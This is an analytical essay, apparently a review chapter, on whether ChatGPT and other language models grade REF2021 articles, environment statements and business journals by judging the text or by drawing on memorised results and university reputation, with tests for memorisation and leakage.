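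Thelwall and colleagues also tried to make the model stricter. They told it to be "a draconian academic expert", allowed half points, and added that research affecting human health is particularly valuable. The average score fell only from 3.55 to 3.47, and the correlation with the proxy fell from 0.134 to 0.117.

The researchers treat the positive result as evidence that ChatGPT can assess medical research to some degree, and they suggest that its underlying correlation with article quality may be moderate. This is right on the favourable assumption, which gives a correlation of 0.134 divided by 0.226, or 0.59. If the grader responded only to departments, its correlation with article quality would be 0.134 multiplied by 0.226, or 0.03. The larger sample corrected the sign of the result, but it doesn't show which of these cases holds.

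The rankings of Leicester and Warwick are evidence against one simple form of leakage, in which ChatGPT just reproduces the published REF results. It placed the top department near the bottom and a bottom department near the top. It could still have used general reputation, or REF results for some universities and not others.

### When a grader exceeds the ceiling

In one field of the large study, ChatGPT's scores correlated with the departmental averages more strongly than the panel's own grades would have. The earlier study had three such cases, in archaeology, English and classics, all within the margin of error. Thelwall and Yaghi were also troubled by the many fields where ChatGPT's correlation was very close to the one the panel's grades would have produced. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model reading abstracts ranked articles almost exactly as the panels had, which they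 call implausible.

Leakage is one explanation, because a grader with direct information about departments can exceed the ceiling. An honest grader can exceed it only by chance, since its correlation with the proxy is its correlation with the true grades multiplied by the ceiling. In the worked example, a department-only grader with an error variance of 0.3 instead of 1.07 would have a correlation of 0.48 with the proxy, well above the ceiling of 0.39.

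Departmental specialities could have the same effect without any leakage. Suppose the strongest computing departments publish mostly on machine learning and the weakest mostly on information systems. A grader that scored machine-learning papers higher regardless of quality would separate strong departments from weak ones better than the panel's grades do, because the panel also gave some machine-learning papers 2* and some information-systems papers 4*. Thelwall and colleagues recognised this risk when they decided against training ChatGPT further on the medical data. They wrote that a model trained on departmental averages could improve by "cheating", by learning the topics of the stronger departments. A model without that training could also favour those topics if it had learned from its ordinary training data which topics are prestigious.

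Writing style is another possibility. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that people in stronger departments may make bolder or more consistent claims in their abstracts, perhaps because of confidence, university advice, or the conventions of the journals they publish in.

Another possible explanation, which would favour the grader, is that it tracks quality more closely than the panel's individual grades do. The ceiling applies to the panel's actual grades, which include assessors' errors that mostly cancel out in a department's average. Suppose half of the 0.49 variance within departments came from inconsistent grading. A grader that perfectly tracked the quality the assessors were trying to judge would then correlate with the proxy at 0.3/√(0.09 + 0.245), or 0.52, again above the ceiling of 0.39. Expert reviewers disagree often enough to make this possible in principle, but it is a lot to expect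 from a model that has read only the abstract.

So a result above the ceiling does not prove leakage, and leakage is still possible below it, as the department-only grader with a correlation of 0.28 shows.

### From departments to single papers

The 0.905 for ChatGPT-5 mini is the most impressive number in these studies and the easiest to misread. It comes from comparing averages with averages, so much of the random error on single articles has cancelled out, as it did in the machine-learning predictions.

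If each department in the worked example submitted 50 articles, averaging would cut the variance of the honest grader's random error by a factor of 50, from 0.58 to 0.012, and raise its correlation with the departmental grades to 0.94. The department-only grader's error variance would fall from 1.07 to 0.021, and its correlation would rise to 0.90. That is almost the same as the best result for ChatGPT-5 mini, although the department-only grader's correlation with the quality of individual articles is 0.11.

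ChatGPT-5 mini is not necessarily such a grader. But we would expect a high correlation between departmental averages from a good judge of papers, a poor judge whose errors cancel out, or a model that has learned universities' reputations. In clinical medicine, GPT-4o mini's correlation rose from 0.134 for articles to 0.395 for departments, even though Leicester and Warwick were large outliers.

Averages may be enough for a funder comparing whole departments. A reader assessing one paper needs the grader to distinguish it from papers by similar researchers at similar institutions. The ρ(g, e) term represents this ability, and the proxy cannot measure it. Testing it would require grades for individual articles, and the REF's article grades no longer exist.

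### Whether ChatGPT could have cheated

Thelwall acknowledges that ChatGPT might "cheat" by using public information about departments, though he thinks this unlikely. In the earlier paper, Thelwall and Yaghi put it more strongly, writing that their positive correlations "could, in theory, be entirely due to this". They suggest that the model could match a title to the REF's list of outputs, or recall the authors' university from a copy of the paper in its training data.

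Besides the awkward format of the REF data, they give four reasons for doubt. The first is that the correlations differed greatly between fields, whereas a strong and universal influence from the public results should have made them high everywhere. This is evidence against the model having every department's results and using them consistently. It is weaker evidence against partial leakage, whose effect would also vary between fields, depending on how much the departments' results differed and how much text about them had reached the training data.

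ChatGPT had also done well on the private scores that Thelwall gave to 51 of his own articles. Because he wrote or co-wrote all of them, differences between universities could hardly explain the ranking. This result shows that a model can agree with an expert without using departmental results, at least for one author in information science, but it does not show how much of the agreement on the REF articles arose this way.

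They also point out that the model received only titles and abstracts, so it would have had to work out the university. Kousha and Thelwall report that ChatGPT could rarely do this in later tests.

The remaining reason is that none of ChatGPT's reports mentioned the quality of an institution. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT was instructed in the system prompt to assess originality, significance and rigour, and would normally justify its score in those terms whatever had influenced it.

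Together, these reasons make it improbable that the correlations come mainly from a model tracing articles to their universities and then to REF results. They are weaker evidence against a less direct kind of leakage. A model may have learned from millions of documents that certain topics, methods and phrases are associated with admired universities, and it could give such abstracts higher scores without identifying any department.

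## What models can recall about the articles they grade

A grader would need to identify who wrote an article, or where they worked, before it could link the abstract to a department's REF results. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether models can recall these details. Recall here means that a model gives the right answer from its training, without searching the web.

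### Four questions about 64,055 articles

Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each article's title and abstract, the same input it receives when grading. He asked it to guess the journal, year of publication, first author's affiliation and number of citations. The word "guess" mattered because when he asked the model to report these facts, it often left fields blank and sometimes answered that the title and abstract did not contain them.

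All the articles were from 2021. One set held the 1,000 most cited articles in Scopus, a large bibliographic database, and another held 1,000 uncited articles. The other eight sets each came from one large journal. The final numbers are slightly lower because Thelwall dropped retracted articles and those without abstracts. He counted an affiliation as correct if the model's wording appeared anywhere in any author's affiliations, which favours the model.

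| Article set | Median citations | Journal correct | Affiliation correct | Year correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncited | 0 | 2.7% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| *Energies* | 9 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| *Physical Review B* | 9 | 41.7% | 1.8% | 20.1% |
| *Frontiers in Psychology* | 10 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 29.3% |
| *PLoS One* | 10 | 3.5% | 9.7% | 31.2% |
| *IEEE Access* | 12 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| *ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces* | 28 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
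| *Chemical Engineering Journal* | 45 | 6.2% | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| *Nature Communications* | 46 | 18.4% | 4.1% | 26.1% |
| Highly cited | 784 | 32.6% | 13.6% | 48.4% |

The model was usually wrong, even about the most cited articles of the year. Many of its answers were stock guesses. It assigned 2,727 of the 11,593 *IEEE Access* articles to "University of XYZ", and 1,845 of the *Physical Review B* articles to Berkeley, though only 26 of those matched the true affiliation. Its affiliation guesses for the highly cited articles did reflect some information about the individual articles, since accuracy fell from 13.6% to 1.2% when Thelwall shuffled the guesses among them. Its citation guesses correlated only weakly with the true counts, at 0.211 in the highly cited set and no more than 0.074 in any of the single-journal sets.

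The model probably didn't reach 42% for *Physical Review B* by recalling individual articles. Its most common answer for that set was *Physical Review Letters*, which it gave 2,505 times. Those answers and the correct ones together make up about 91% of the set. A model that recognised the kind of physics and picked one of two obvious journals would produce the same pattern. The figures for years are also weak evidence of recall, since a model that always answered 2021 would have scored 100%.

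Within a journal, the model was not always more accurate about articles with more citations. In *Chemical Engineering Journal*, its accuracy fell as citations rose. The model placed one article with 448 citations in the wrong journal and the wrong year, and guessed that nobody had cited it.

Thelwall also gave the highly cited and uncited sets to ChatGPT 4.1 and five open-weight models. The open-weight models named the right journal for between 23.8% and 39.6% of the highly cited articles. ChatGPT 4.1 did so for 56.8% of them, but for only 6.4% of the uncited articles.

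### Whether poor recall rules out cheating

Thelwall concludes that smaller models without web access "will rarely cheat by eliciting citation information or journal reputation". He therefore considers it extremely unlikely that ChatGPT 4o-mini traced articles to REF results.

The argument is strong for that model and that route, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose the model identified the university for 14% of articles, as in the highly cited set, and its scores for those articles followed the departmental averages perfectly. If its other scores varied just as much but were unrelated to departments, its overall correlation with the departmental-mean proxy would be about 0.14. At 5%, which is closer to the single-journal sets, the correlation would be 0.05. ChatGPT 4o-mini's average correlation within REF fields was 0.252, so this route could explain only part of it.

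Thelwall asked about venues and years, though, which are hard for a model to recall. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references in twenty areas of computer science and checked them by hand. The model learned titles and first authors most easily. Venues needed far more repetition in the training data, and the model had hardly learned years. Thelwall didn't ask for authors' names, so a model could have failed his test and still been able to name an article's authors.

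The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. ChatGPT 4.1, the strongest of them, dates from April 2025. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Two of the models Thelwall tested, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.220 and 0.209. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.623, GPT-5.4 0.761, Claude Opus 4.6 0.806 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.847.

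These scores are not directly comparable with Thelwall's percentages, because a model that chooses its own references can stick to the ones it knows best. But the gap is large, and Thelwall's reassuring result comes from a model with much less to recall than GPT-5 Mini, whose average scores for departments closely tracked the REF results.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 of the models. With q for the quality of recall, P for the model's size in billions of parameters and S for the number of published works on the topic,

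ln(q / (1 − q)) = 1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19.

The odds, q/(1 − q), are therefore about 4.4 times as high for a model ten times larger, and about 1.6 times as high for a topic with ten times the literature. Larger models also recall less famous papers. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The formula leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, but it suggests that what was true of ChatGPT 4o-mini in 2025 will be less true of each new generation of models.

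Thelwall's findings apply only to models that run offline or through a programming interface with search turned off. When Thelwall asked ChatGPT 5, with search on, about an article in *Energies*, it returned the correct journal, issue, date, author and affiliation, and an accurate citation count. A grader with the same access could also look up the department's REF profile.

### Recall and influence

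Suppose dozens of web pages praised the invented paper "Safe exploration for warehouse robots" without mentioning that its authors worked at Northmoor. A model trained on those pages might give the affiliation as "Berkeley", yet score the paper 4* because it associates the title with praise. If the pages praised the paper partly because Northmoor is a famous department, the department's reputation has affected the score even though the model can't name the department. Thelwall describes the same mechanism, in which text about an article can make a positive or negative response more likely although the model keeps no record of the article itself.

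A model might also name Northmoor correctly without using that information in its grading. ChatGPT similarly graded the squirrel-surgeon paper without using its stored information about squirrels. To find out what information a grader uses, researchers have to change that information and check whether the score changes, as in experiments that swap authors' names.

There is good evidence that models store more about papers than they can state. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. They measured error as the share of names across the true and generated lists that did not appear in both. For papers with at most two citations, error exceeded 0.98 for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Computer science was one of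 the two fields with the lowest error, which makes it less likely that AI papers will be unfamiliar to models.

They then showed GPT-4o four complete author lists for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. Even for papers with at most two citations, it succeeded 79% of the time after correction for lucky guesses. The wrong lists came from the same broad field, so the model may partly have matched names to specialities. When the researchers built the wrong lists by substituting a real collaborator of the first author, performance dropped but stayed far above chance. If GPT-4o, one of the graders in the large REF comparison, fails to name an author from a title, that is therefore only weak evidence that it cannot link the title to the people who wrote the paper.

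Zhong and colleagues also examined the internal state of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, just before they began to answer. A simple regression on that state explained 61.5% of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale) for Qwen and 58.5% for Mistral, compared with 13% for the wording of the title alone. So these models already represent something about how well known a paper is before they answer.

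That seems at odds with the near-zero correlations Thelwall got by asking ChatGPT 4o-mini for citation counts. The two studies used different models and samples. The papers in Zhong and colleagues' sample ranged from no citations to more than 4,000, which makes the variation easier to explain. Asking a model for a number may also be a poor way to find out what it has stored. Neither study tested whether this stored information affects a quality score.

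### Tests for memorised text

The most direct test for memorisation is to give a model part of a document and see whether it can supply the rest. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, did this with tables of data, so their method suits REF results. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening rows of a file, or several consecutive rows from the middle, and asked for the next row word for word. In another version, they removed one distinctive value from a row, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and asked the model to fill it in.

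Both models reproduced the opening rows of all six popular datasets that were online before 2021. GPT-4 also completed rows from random positions in four of them, including the passenger list of the *Titanic*. The researchers found no memorisation of five newer or less accessible datasets.

Memorisation also inflated the models' apparent skill. Given a few examples, GPT-4 predicted which *Titanic* passengers survived with 96% accuracy. When the researchers altered names, identifiers and irrelevant digits, accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% of a standard statistical method. Across the memorised datasets, small changes and reformatting lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 percentage points, but they made no real difference on the unfamiliar datasets.

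Someone could run this test on the REF results for a few dollars by giving the model the name of a university and a UoA and asking for the percentage of outputs rated 4*, to one decimal place. The model would be unlikely to guess a figure like the 10.7% for computing at Birmingham City University, so correct answers would suggest recall. Thelwall's four questions did not include this one, so his case against leakage from the spreadsheet is indirect.

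A run of exact answers would show that the model had memorised the results, but failure would be less conclusive because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a model may have memorised a table that no prompt can extract. Models are also likely to recall popular datasets more easily than the REF file, since the first rows of those datasets appear in many programmers' notebooks online.

Memorising a text is different from memorising a verdict on it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 US congressional bills, and it completed 344 exactly. It also predicted correctly whether a bill had passed the House 91.2% of the time, which they attribute to the texts being in its training data. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so a model that answered "no" every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. The exact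 completions are therefore convincing evidence that GPT-4o had memorised some of the descriptions, but its predictions are no evidence that it remembered which bills passed. Similarly, if an AI grader can recite an article's abstract, it is still an open question whether it remembers the grade the article received.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data without asking the model to reproduce it, typically by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

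Methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data work poorly on ordinary models. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used the Pythia models, whose training data order is known, and compared texts a model had already processed with texts from the same collection that it had not yet reached. No method did significantly better than chance at any model size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Detection works much better after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on fine-tuned models.

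Membership inference might therefore detect that someone had fine-tuned a grader on a set of rated papers. It is little use for an off-the-shelf chatbot, and even a perfect method would show only that the article was in the model's training data. That is probably true anyway of a REF article in an open-access journal.

### The parallel case of economic forecasting

Economists face a similar problem when they give a model old news and ask it to forecast what came next, because its training data may include the outcome. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of the indicator and the date. For dates before the model's October 2023 training cutoff, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 for GDP growth. For dates after the cutoff, the errors were 0.26 and 0.95.

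Telling the model not to use later information from its training data made almost no difference. The researchers instructed it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. Its answers were correct for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, 40% of its answers were correct. An instruction to grade "only on the basis of the abstract" may also fail to stop a model from using what it can recall about the article.

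Hiding names did not reliably work either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, people, places, dates and numbers from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it gave the correct quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

LLM graders of REF articles don't see names either, so this bears on how well withholding names protects against recall. An ordinary journal article is much more obscure than Apple, but its abstract is more distinctive than a paragraph about sales growth, and nobody has disguised it.

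If a model has seen the outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and an incorrect one from lack of skill or from reproducing what forecasters believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no amount of data from such forecasts can separate these explanations without further assumptions. They also argue that any test for memorisation gives only a lower bound, because a different prompt might draw out more. Thelwall's pilot is a small example, since changing "report" to "guess" produced answers from a model that had earlier responded that it had none.

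The parallel is limited because the unemployment rate for a given month appears in many documents, whereas a REF article has no published grade for the model to recall. The model can draw only on associations with authors, topics and departments. Exact recall is therefore a much smaller threat here, and subtler kinds of influence matter relatively more.

Comparing results before and after the cutoff is the cleanest of these methods, and newer work has replicated the economists' finding. *MemTrial* (2026) tested several models that manage investment portfolios. All of them recalled returns from before their cutoffs and hardly any from after. When the dates were hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolio beat an equally weighted one by 0.13 percentage points a month before the cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points a month afterwards.

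The REF articles allow only a partial version of this comparison because they are all older than the graders. The departmental results, however, came out in May 2022, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that older versions of GPT-3.5 have a cutoff of September 2021. In clinical medicine, Thelwall and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 turbo agreed with the proxy nearly as well as GPT-4o mini did. If their version had the September 2021 cutoff, its agreement can't have come from the REF2021 results, though it could still have come from the 2014 results or from reputation.

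### Measuring whether recall reaches the answer

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test whether what a model can recall affects its forecasts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure, L, is the combined probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

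Separately, the model read news headlines and produced a forecast, F. The researchers then fitted

actual return = a + bF + cL + h(F × L) + error.

If the model forecasts from the headline alone, its forecasts should be about as good for days it can recall as for days it can't, and h should be near zero. A positive h means the forecasts are better for days the model can recall more about.

They found a positive h. An increase of one standard deviation in L raised the effect of the forecast by about 32%. In a second test, on companies' investment plans, the increase was about 12%. Both results were no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff, as expected if memory was the cause.

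The same design would suit an LLM grader. L could be the probability that the model assigns to the article's true university, F could be its score for the abstract, and the outcome could be the departmental average. A positive h would be an ambiguous warning, because models recall famous articles best and famous articles may also be easier to grade. Gao and colleagues could check for this kind of explanation with data from after the cutoff, but there is no such data for the REF articles.

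A simpler option is to ask the model whether it recognises the paper. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a forecast, a statement of whether the model remembers the event, and details that would confirm the memory. Adding a similar question to a grading prompt would take almost no work. It would detect a grader that can recognise the paper, but miss one whose score is influenced by the paper's reputation without any recognition.

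### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues state formally when a test result can be trusted to hold beyond the test. For each text r, let D be 1 if the researcher's sample includes it and 0 if not, let t record whether the model's training data included it, and let ℓ be the size of the model's error on it. The condition is that

E[ Σ D × ( q(t | D = 1) / q(t) − 1 ) × ℓ ] = 0,

where the sum runs over all relevant texts and q stands for probability. The part in brackets measures how much the fact that the researcher chose a text changes the chance that the model trained on it. If the researcher's choices make training texts more likely, and the model makes smaller errors on those texts, the test flatters the model.

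Suppose a grader is off by 0.2 stars on articles from its training data and by 0.6 stars on others. If 80% of the test articles were in the training data, its average error on the test will be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 stars, but its average error on papers that appear next month will be 0.6 stars.

The condition depends on which papers the result is meant to cover. A random sample from a fixed collection satisfies it for that collection, because the random draw is independent of what the model's developer included in the training data. When researchers test the whole collection, they draw no sample, and Ludwig and colleagues allow only descriptive conclusions about it. Thelwall's comparison covers most of the journal articles in REF2021. It soundly describes how far GPT-4o agrees with the proxy on those articles, including any agreement that came from memory. We can't infer from it how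 GPT-4o would do on a new paper unless we assume that memory contributed little.

They recommend either testing models with fixed, published weights on documents from after their training cutoff, or testing on documents that were never public. Sheffield's internal reviews only partly meet the second standard, because the articles themselves were public. In economics, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates in real time, before the official figures exist.

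Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it too narrow to define the problem as overlap between texts. A model can benefit from hindsight even on a text it has never seen, because it learned in training how things turned out. Likewise, a model trained up to 2023 has some idea which research topics of 2015 went on to matter, and so did the REF panels when they judged the significance of articles from that year. Part of the agreement between the model and the panels may come from this shared hindsight, which neither a model nor an expert has about a paper published last week.

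## Environment statements and journal lists, where the ranking is public

A model can grade from memory only if it can identify what it is reading and has already learned a rating for it. Both are difficult with REF articles, because the abstracts don't include names and the panels' grades for individual articles no longer exist. Researchers have also tested ChatGPT on two kinds of material that each remove one of these difficulties. REF2021 environment statements refer repeatedly to the universities that wrote them, and business journals have published grades that circulate as plain text.

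### Statements that identify their authors

Each department in REF2021 wrote an environment statement describing how it supports research. The statement covers strategy, staff and doctoral students, income and facilities, and collaboration. The panels judged whether the environment was lively and supportive and whether the department had the people and money to keep it that way. Their judgment made up 15% of the department's overall score.

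Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, used ChatGPT 4o-mini to score 1,872 of these statements. They told the model to be "a very strict academic expert", allowed half points and averaged five runs. They gave the model only the statement, while the panels also had statistics on income and doctorates, and a separate statement about the whole university.

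This design avoids the main weakness of the article studies, which used a departmental mean as a proxy for each article's score. Each department wrote one statement and received one published environment profile, so the researchers could compare each document with something close to its own score. A perfect grader could therefore have come close to a correlation of 1.

The rank correlation was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 UoAs and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. It was highest in sociology, at 0.794. Only classics, with 17 statements, and clinical medicine, with 31, had no significant rank correlation. As with articles, ChatGPT's scores were too high. They averaged above 3.65 in every UoA, and the most common score was 4*.

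The researchers also tried two newer models on the 58 statements in UoA 34, which covers communication, media studies and information science. The Pearson correlations with the panel's scores were 0.81 for ChatGPT 5, 0.68 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.67 for Gemini Flash 2.5. Kousha and colleagues conclude that the results tend to validate both the panels' scores and ChatGPT's, "assuming that they are independent of each other", which is a large assumption for these documents.

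### From press release to score

It is hard to hide which university an environment statement came from. King's College London's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* for clinical medicine begins with the name of the university and the UoA. It then repeatedly refers to "King's" and names the department's partner hospitals, research centres and senior staff. The researchers removed headings before giving the statements to ChatGPT, but names in the text would have remained. One ChatGPT report they reproduce attributes the statement to Cardiff University's School of Medicine.

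Kousha and colleagues think ChatGPT is unlikely to have connected the environment statements with the official REF results, because of the format of those results. They consider it more plausible that ChatGPT made the connection through publicity. King's College London's *REF2021* (2022), a news item from the day the results came out, reports that clinical medicine "achieved the top score for research environment (100% 4*)". Loughborough University announced the same score for its communication department in UoA 34. Newspapers also covered the results. Times Higher Education's *REF 2021* article on UoA 34 places Cardiff second and Leicester third overall.

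Exact scores are also available outside the spreadsheet. The University of Leeds' *Results summary* lists, in ordinary text, the average environment score of every department Leeds entered, including 3.85 for UoA 34 and 3.25 for clinical medicine. The format of the official data is therefore a weaker safeguard here than it was for articles, where the model would also have had to work out the university.

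Most of this publicity is favourable, since universities have little reason to issue press releases about poor results. A model trained on it would have more information about the best departments than about the worst. It could favour departments praised in its training data even if it had not learned their scores.

Some environment statements include earlier panel ratings. Inglis's slides, *Assessing Research Environment in the RAE*, reproduce part of the University of Cumbria's statement for business, which reports that the panel rated 12% of its REF2014 submission at 4*. The REF2021 panel could also read that figure. A grader that relied on it would not need to have memorized any ratings, but it would be following an earlier panel instead of assessing the environment.

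### What went wrong in clinical medicine

In clinical medicine, ChatGPT 4o-mini's rank correlation with the panel was 0.301. The model gave the top score, 4*, to 23 of the 31 departments, while the panel gave it to only four. When the researchers repeated the test with ChatGPT 5.1, the correlation was similar, at 0.306, and the model's average score was 3.8.

This is good evidence against simple recall. The universities' names were in the text, and at least some of the results were on ordinary web pages. A model that reproduced those results would have put King's at the top and Leeds, with 3.25, well below it, but this model gave three quarters of the departments the same score.

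It is weaker evidence against a general bias towards admired universities. Once a model has given a department 4*, favourable associations can't raise the score any further. To separate the departments at the top, the model would have to recall that some of them did less well, and publicity contains little information of that kind.

Kousha and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve memory. Medical schools have large research incomes, careful ethical oversight and direct effects on health, so nearly all of them look excellent on their own. The panel members could compare departments within the field, but ChatGPT scored each statement in isolation and couldn't tell that an impressive income was normal for a medical school.

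Scores bunched at the top even more in an earlier experiment on impact case studies, five-page accounts of how research has benefited society. Kousha and Thelwall (2024), in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores for 6,220 case studies with departmental averages, because the scores for individual cases no longer exist. The correlation was 0.235 when the model was given only the title, 0.337 with the title and summary, and 0.175 with the full text. With the full text, the model gave 99% of the cases 4* on all five runs.

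The full text contains more clues to the university, such as references to the underlying research. If recalled results had been driving the scores, those clues might have raised the correlation. The correlation was lower, but this is little evidence about recall, because almost every score was 4*, which left hardly any variation for memory or judgement to explain. One reason more text can make a grader worse may be that a case study is written to persuade, so each extra page adds favourable claims. Stricter instructions barely helped, lowering the average for titles and summaries from 3.85 to 3.64 at most and raising the correlation by about 0.01.

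### Better judgement or better memory

ChatGPT 5's improvement in UoA 34 is harder to interpret. With 58 statements, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.70 to 0.88 for ChatGPT 5 and from 0.51 to 0.80 for ChatGPT 4o-mini. Both models scored the same statements, so the gain is more likely to be real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also used the programming interface for ChatGPT 4o-mini but the public websites for the newer models, and they do not report turning off web search. A model with search could have looked up the public ranking.

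A correlation of 0.81 could come from reading the statements. In *What is a high-quality research environment?*, Inglis, Gadd and Stokoe (2024) used a program that sorts words into topics according to which ones tend to appear together, ignoring their order. Eight general topics accounted for 58.9% of the variation in environment scores across all fields, equivalent to a correlation of 0.77. Adding staff numbers, grant income and doctorates raised this to 69%, or a correlation of 0.83. These figures are only loosely comparable with ChatGPT's, because the researchers fitted their formula to the same scores it was predicting. But they show that word counts and a few statistics can account for much of the variation in scores without the program recalling anything about a university.

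The most informative topic was one Inglis and colleagues labelled "immature research environment", and statements with more of it scored lower. They take their results to mean that the way departments write their statements contributes substantially to their scores. That may be so, but a department with a weak environment also has less to write about, and a correlation can't separate the effect of the writing from that of the substance.

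ChatGPT 5's reports are consistent with it having read the statements more closely than ChatGPT 4o-mini did. It gave 29 of the 58 statements an average score of 3.5 or lower, and it mentioned funding as a weakness for all 29, often quoting the amount. In Inglis's analysis, staff numbers, income and doctorates alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, so ChatGPT 5 could have improved considerably on ChatGPT 4o-mini by comparing the sums of money more carefully. But it might also have used income to justify low scores that it had reached in some other way.

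We can estimate how much memory the gain would require. Suppose ChatGPT 5 was no better at judging than ChatGPT 4o-mini, but recalled the exact scores of a share p of the departments. If its scores were equally spread out in both groups, the overall correlation would be about

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.68.

This reaches 0.81 when p is 0.41, or about 24 of the 58 departments. A large model could have stored that many results, since the complete results for UoA 34 are only 58 numbers. But the same rate of recall in clinical medicine would have raised the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.59, and ChatGPT 5.1 reached only 0.306. A model is unlikely to know the results of media departments but not those of medical schools, so exact recall probably doesn't explain the whole gain unless the model searched the web.

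Reputation is harder to exclude, because it may have influenced the panels too. Kousha and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014 exercise in which members of the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, tended to receive higher environment scores even after allowing for income and size. If reputation did influence the panels, a newer model with more information about which universities people admire would agree with them better, even without recalling any REF results.

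A simple first test would be to give each model only the name of the university and the UoA, and ask it to estimate the environment score. If ChatGPT 5 beat ChatGPT 4o-mini by a similar margin without seeing the statements, reading them better could not be the main reason for its lead.

Researchers could also replace the names of the university, staff and places in an environment statement with those of another university and see whether the score changed. A grader that relied on the statement's content would give roughly the same score after the swap. *Prestige over merit* (2025) used this approach for peer review and found that a language model gave lower quality scores to work with low-prestige affiliations in all three fields tested. The editing would have to be thorough, since a distinctive building or grant could still identify the original department.

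Unpublished scores would be better still. The next exercise, REF 2029, piloted its new assessment of research culture, and its *People, Culture and Environment (PCE) Pilot* promised the participating universities confidential feedback. However, the *PCE Pilot Report* warns that the panels did no formal calibration and that comparisons between institutions would not be robust. A rank correlation depends on those comparisons, so the panels would first have to rescore the submissions to a common standard.

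### Business journals and their published grades

Business academics use journal rankings to decide where to publish and whom to appoint or promote. Two of the main ones are the Academic Journal Guide from the Chartered Association of Business Schools (CABS) and the list from the Australian Business Deans Council (ABDC), which grades 2,680 journals A*, A, B or C. Experts compile both, using some citation data.

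*ChatGPT Ranking of Business and Management Journals With Article Quality Scores* (Thelwall, 2025) compared these lists with ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores for 10,600 business articles from REF2021. The scores were again based only on titles and abstracts. Thelwall corrected them for a slight tendency to score newer articles higher, then averaged them for each journal. He also built a REF-based score for each journal by averaging the departmental-mean proxy over its articles.

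| Rankings compared | All 629 journals | 43 journals with at least 50 articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and CABS | 0.398 | 0.438 |
| ChatGPT and ABDC | 0.390 | 0.510 |
| ChatGPT and REF-based score | 0.483 | 0.830 |
| CABS and ABDC | 0.758 | 0.526 |
| REF-based score and CABS | 0.675 | 0.717 |
| REF-based score and ABDC | 0.630 | 0.583 |

The journal lists are much easier for a model to learn than the REF spreadsheet. Copies and extracts appear in many places, often with a journal's name and grade on the same line. *Evaluating Journal Quality* (2016), for example, prints grades from an earlier version of the CABS list in this way. Yet among the 43 larger journals, ChatGPT agreed far better with the REF-based scores, which nobody had published as a ranking of journals, than with the lists. If it had been grading from memory, we might expect it to agree best with the lists.

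The low agreement is weak evidence against recall, because it may have arisen only because the prompt hid the journal's name. Even if ChatGPT had memorised both lists, it would have had to recognise where each article had appeared before it could use them. Thelwall found that the same model could seldom do this for most of the journals he tested.

The agreement isn't especially low either, given that the two expert lists correlate at only 0.526 across the 43 journals. A grader that copied the CABS list exactly would reach 0.526 against the ABDC list, almost the same as ChatGPT's 0.510. The lists also have few levels, so many journals tie, and a finely graded average can't match them closely.

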